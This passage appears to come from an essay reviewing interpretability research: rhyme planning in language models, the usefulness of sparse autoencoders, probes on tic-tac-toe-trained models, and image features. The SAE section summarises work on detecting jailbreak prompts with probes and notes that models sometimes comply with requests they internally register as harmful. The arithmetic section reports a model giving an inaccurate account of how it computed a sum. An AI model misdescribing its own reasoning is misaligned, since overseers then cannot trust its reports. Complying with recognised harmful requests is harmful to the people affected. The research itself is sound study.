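They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases, although one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had no effect at any token other than the line break. Adding a strong feature shows that the model can write towards a given word. The suppression test is better evidence that it normally does, because it interferes with a plan the model had formed on its own.

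Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are ones where it succeeded. Researchers who later tested open-weight models disagree about how common planning is.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning universal in language models. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between its average activations for lines with each rhyme and added it at a single token. All the models could be steered at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break.

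Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because it resembles replacing that word. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would still use the altered word and so produce the new rhyme. The case for planning therefore depends on another test, in which Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. The model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had helped set it up.

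Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less preparation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets. But the words the models wrote with steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the words they wrote without it. The models usually attended to the first line only near the end of the second, when they picked up the rhyme.

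The disagreement may partly be about how far ahead the model plans. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a specific word that was active shortly before that word, for example before the phrase "in the night". This would count as preparation under Maar and colleagues' completion test, even if the model had not planned the whole line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether language models use the information that probes can read from them. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide (48 to 78 percent) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B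 almost never switched, and kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

Using only the probes, we would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break, but only Gemma used it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. In Gemma, five attention heads account for most of the effect by copying the rhyme to the line break.

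Rhymes provide some ground truth because a pronouncing dictionary can check them, although it misses some valid ones. But no program can compute the best second line of a poem. Researchers studying chess could select puzzles with a single good continuation and look for that move, whereas with a poem they have to infer what the model planned from what it writes.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

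Language and image models have no known board to score SAEs against, so some researchers have judged SAEs by whether they help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results when they used SAEs to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and the test included jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They had hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

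An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some relevant information. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

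In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Combining SAEs with other methods didn't consistently beat using those methods alone. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers add that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. It was also a poor guide for the SAEs trained on Chess-GPT.

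Linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, as they do at recovering the board in games. In games, the gap was clearly a failure of the SAEs. Smith and colleagues can't conclude the same about harmful intent, because the model may have no single concept of it for an SAE to find. In that case, the probe succeeds by combining many other concepts.

Results are worse on synthetic data, which avoids this ambiguity because its features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created such data and found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the features.

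Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that the negative results come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. A researcher who wants to detect harmful intent already knows the concept and can train a probe for it directly. An SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, as when asking which properties of a headline predict clicks. Nobody would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at a line break unless they already suspected that the model was planning that word.

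Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand, though it may be a familiar one. This is a lower standard than finding chess concepts that grandmasters lack. Smith and colleagues met it when they used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

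Claims about discovery therefore also need a comparison with other methods, and a game would be a good setting for one. Someone could write a list of board properties, hide it from two groups of researchers, one with an SAE and one with simpler tools, and count how many of the properties each group finds.

### Answers that the model does not give

Language models can fail to use information they contain. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model was usually correct, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were in between.

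When the researchers took cases where these mid-sized models failed and multiplied the activations of features for the planned word by five, the models chose "an" much more often. The features were therefore connected to the right output but too weak to outweigh the more common word. There were also fewer of these features than in successful cases, so the models may not have fully represented the answer. In a related test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

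Jailbreaks may offer a more serious example. Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt as harmful whether or not the model refused it, and their probe predicted these labels almost perfectly. A model can therefore carry out a harmful request even when its activations contain enough information to identify the request as harmful.

But neither the probe nor the label shows that the model uses this information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a probe to a device that reads a word from the ripples after someone throws its letters into a pond. The device may work perfectly, but the pond doesn't represent the word in any meaningful sense. By contrast, the intervention on the "accountant" features changed what the model wrote.

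### A language model trained on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to play tic-tac-toe. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on ordinary text. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, and a program can find the best moves in all of them.

With the same answer format, the original models found a best move in at most 8 percent of positions, and the trained ones in 27 to 76 percent. But training hardly changed what linear probes could read from the middle layer of the best model. Even before training, the probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They scored lower on strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and on which boards are rotations or reflections of each other. Training changed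 these lower scores by no more than 0.005.

Nagar and Tan also used SAEs trained on general text to map the activations. During training, the stage of the game became much more prominent in the middle layers, but strategic situations never formed clear groups. They conclude that the models learned to make better use of information in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts.

The models' behaviour supports part of this. The best model found the right move 73 percent of the time when the prompt described the board in words, but only 44 percent when the prompt drew it with characters. When the board was rotated or reflected, the models chose the corresponding move only a little more than half the time.

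The maps are weaker evidence, since a property can be prominent without affecting the move. Steering in the middle layers along the direction for whose turn it was didn't change the output. The researchers also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning, so this analysis would miss any fork the model worked out while writing.

Patching gave a clearer result. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. After patching at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. But layer 25 is so close to the output that its activations may already contain the chosen move, so the test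 shows where the decision is complete but little about how the model makes it.

The models also responded to impossible boards with ordinary moves, although probes separated these boards from possible ones perfectly. Nagar and Tan treat this as information that the model represents but doesn't act on. However, the probes could have achieved most of their accuracy just by detecting an impossible number of Xs or Os. About 96 percent of the 14,205 unreachable ways to fill the grid have this flaw, so if the test boards were a random sample of these, a probe that detected only wrong counts would score about 0.98 out of 1. The ordinary moves could be a result of training, which rewarded the models for giving a move and never for objecting to the board.

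### What researchers check in image models

An image classifier receives a picture and outputs a label, so it has no sequence of moves to track or plan. It can be compared with game-playing networks mainly through its features. Peng and colleagues note that early SAEs trained directly on images found features such as edges, and that researchers also apply SAEs to the activations of vision models.

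Researchers often identify what a feature responds to by comparing its activations with human labels. If people have outlined every dog in a set of photographs, a program can measure how well a "dog" feature matches the outlines. But people disagree about unclear cases and label only the categories they were asked to label. A feature for a certain fur texture might look like an imprecise dog feature because nobody labelled the texture. Labels for proteins have the same problem.

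Feature visualisation needs no labels. The researcher starts with an image $x$ and changes its pixels to increase the feature's activation $a_i(x)$, usually with a penalty $R(x)$ that discourages unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a_i(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

The result is one image that activates the feature strongly. A person still has to interpret it, and the choice of penalty affects how it looks. The feature may also respond to quite different things in real photographs, especially at moderate activations.

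Computer-generated scenes come closest to a board game because the program that draws them has an exact record of every object's shape, colour and position. It can change one of these, such as the colour of a cube, while keeping the rest fixed, which allows the same tests as adding or removing a chess piece. It is still uncertain whether a feature that tracks a cube's position in these scenes would also track the position of a chair in a crowded room.

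### Synthetic tasks and the particular advantages of games

These examples raise an objection to the case for studying games, because exact labels come from synthetic tasks, which also exist for text and images. The box texts, for instance, have labels as reliable as those for an Othello board. Othello-GPT itself has a language model's architecture and learned by predicting the next token, so only its data makes it a game-playing network.

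Arithmetic in a large language model is another example. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, some features produced an estimate near 92 and others produced the last digit, 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could show, without using a game, that this description was wrong.

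The objection is correct about labels, but a smaller difference remains. The labels in Othello cover the network's entire training task, while sums are a tiny part of what a language model learns. Someone who tested only sums would have missed that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in lists of academic references, where the model used it to predict a year of publication from the journal's volume number.

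But researchers can also train a small network only on synthetic text, which again raises the question of whether the results transfer. Tang and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work on small models trained specifically to track changes of state. Those models combined the changes layer by layer, but the general language models that read about the boxes did not. Findings from Othello may fail to transfer for the same reason.

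People may be able to learn from a network that plays a game such as chess better than they do, even though the rules are simple. Most synthetic tasks don't offer this opportunity. A program that generates texts about boxes already has everything needed to answer the questions, so people can't learn anything about boxes from a network trained on those texts. Formal mathematics may be more like chess, since a program can check a proof that people would not have found.

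Games also have well-studied algorithms, which give researchers specific steps to look for in a network. Researchers studying a Sokoban agent know what path-finding involves, and those studying AlphaZero's network know that it learned to imitate a tree search. Arithmetic has this advantage too, but there is no standard algorithm for writing the second line of a couplet.

Some game-playing networks, such as AlphaZero, learn without human data, so they can't have picked up their concepts from human text. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning on models that had already been trained on large amounts of human text, which may well have included advice on tic-tac-toe. If a probe shows that one of these models represents forks, the model could have learned the idea from that text.
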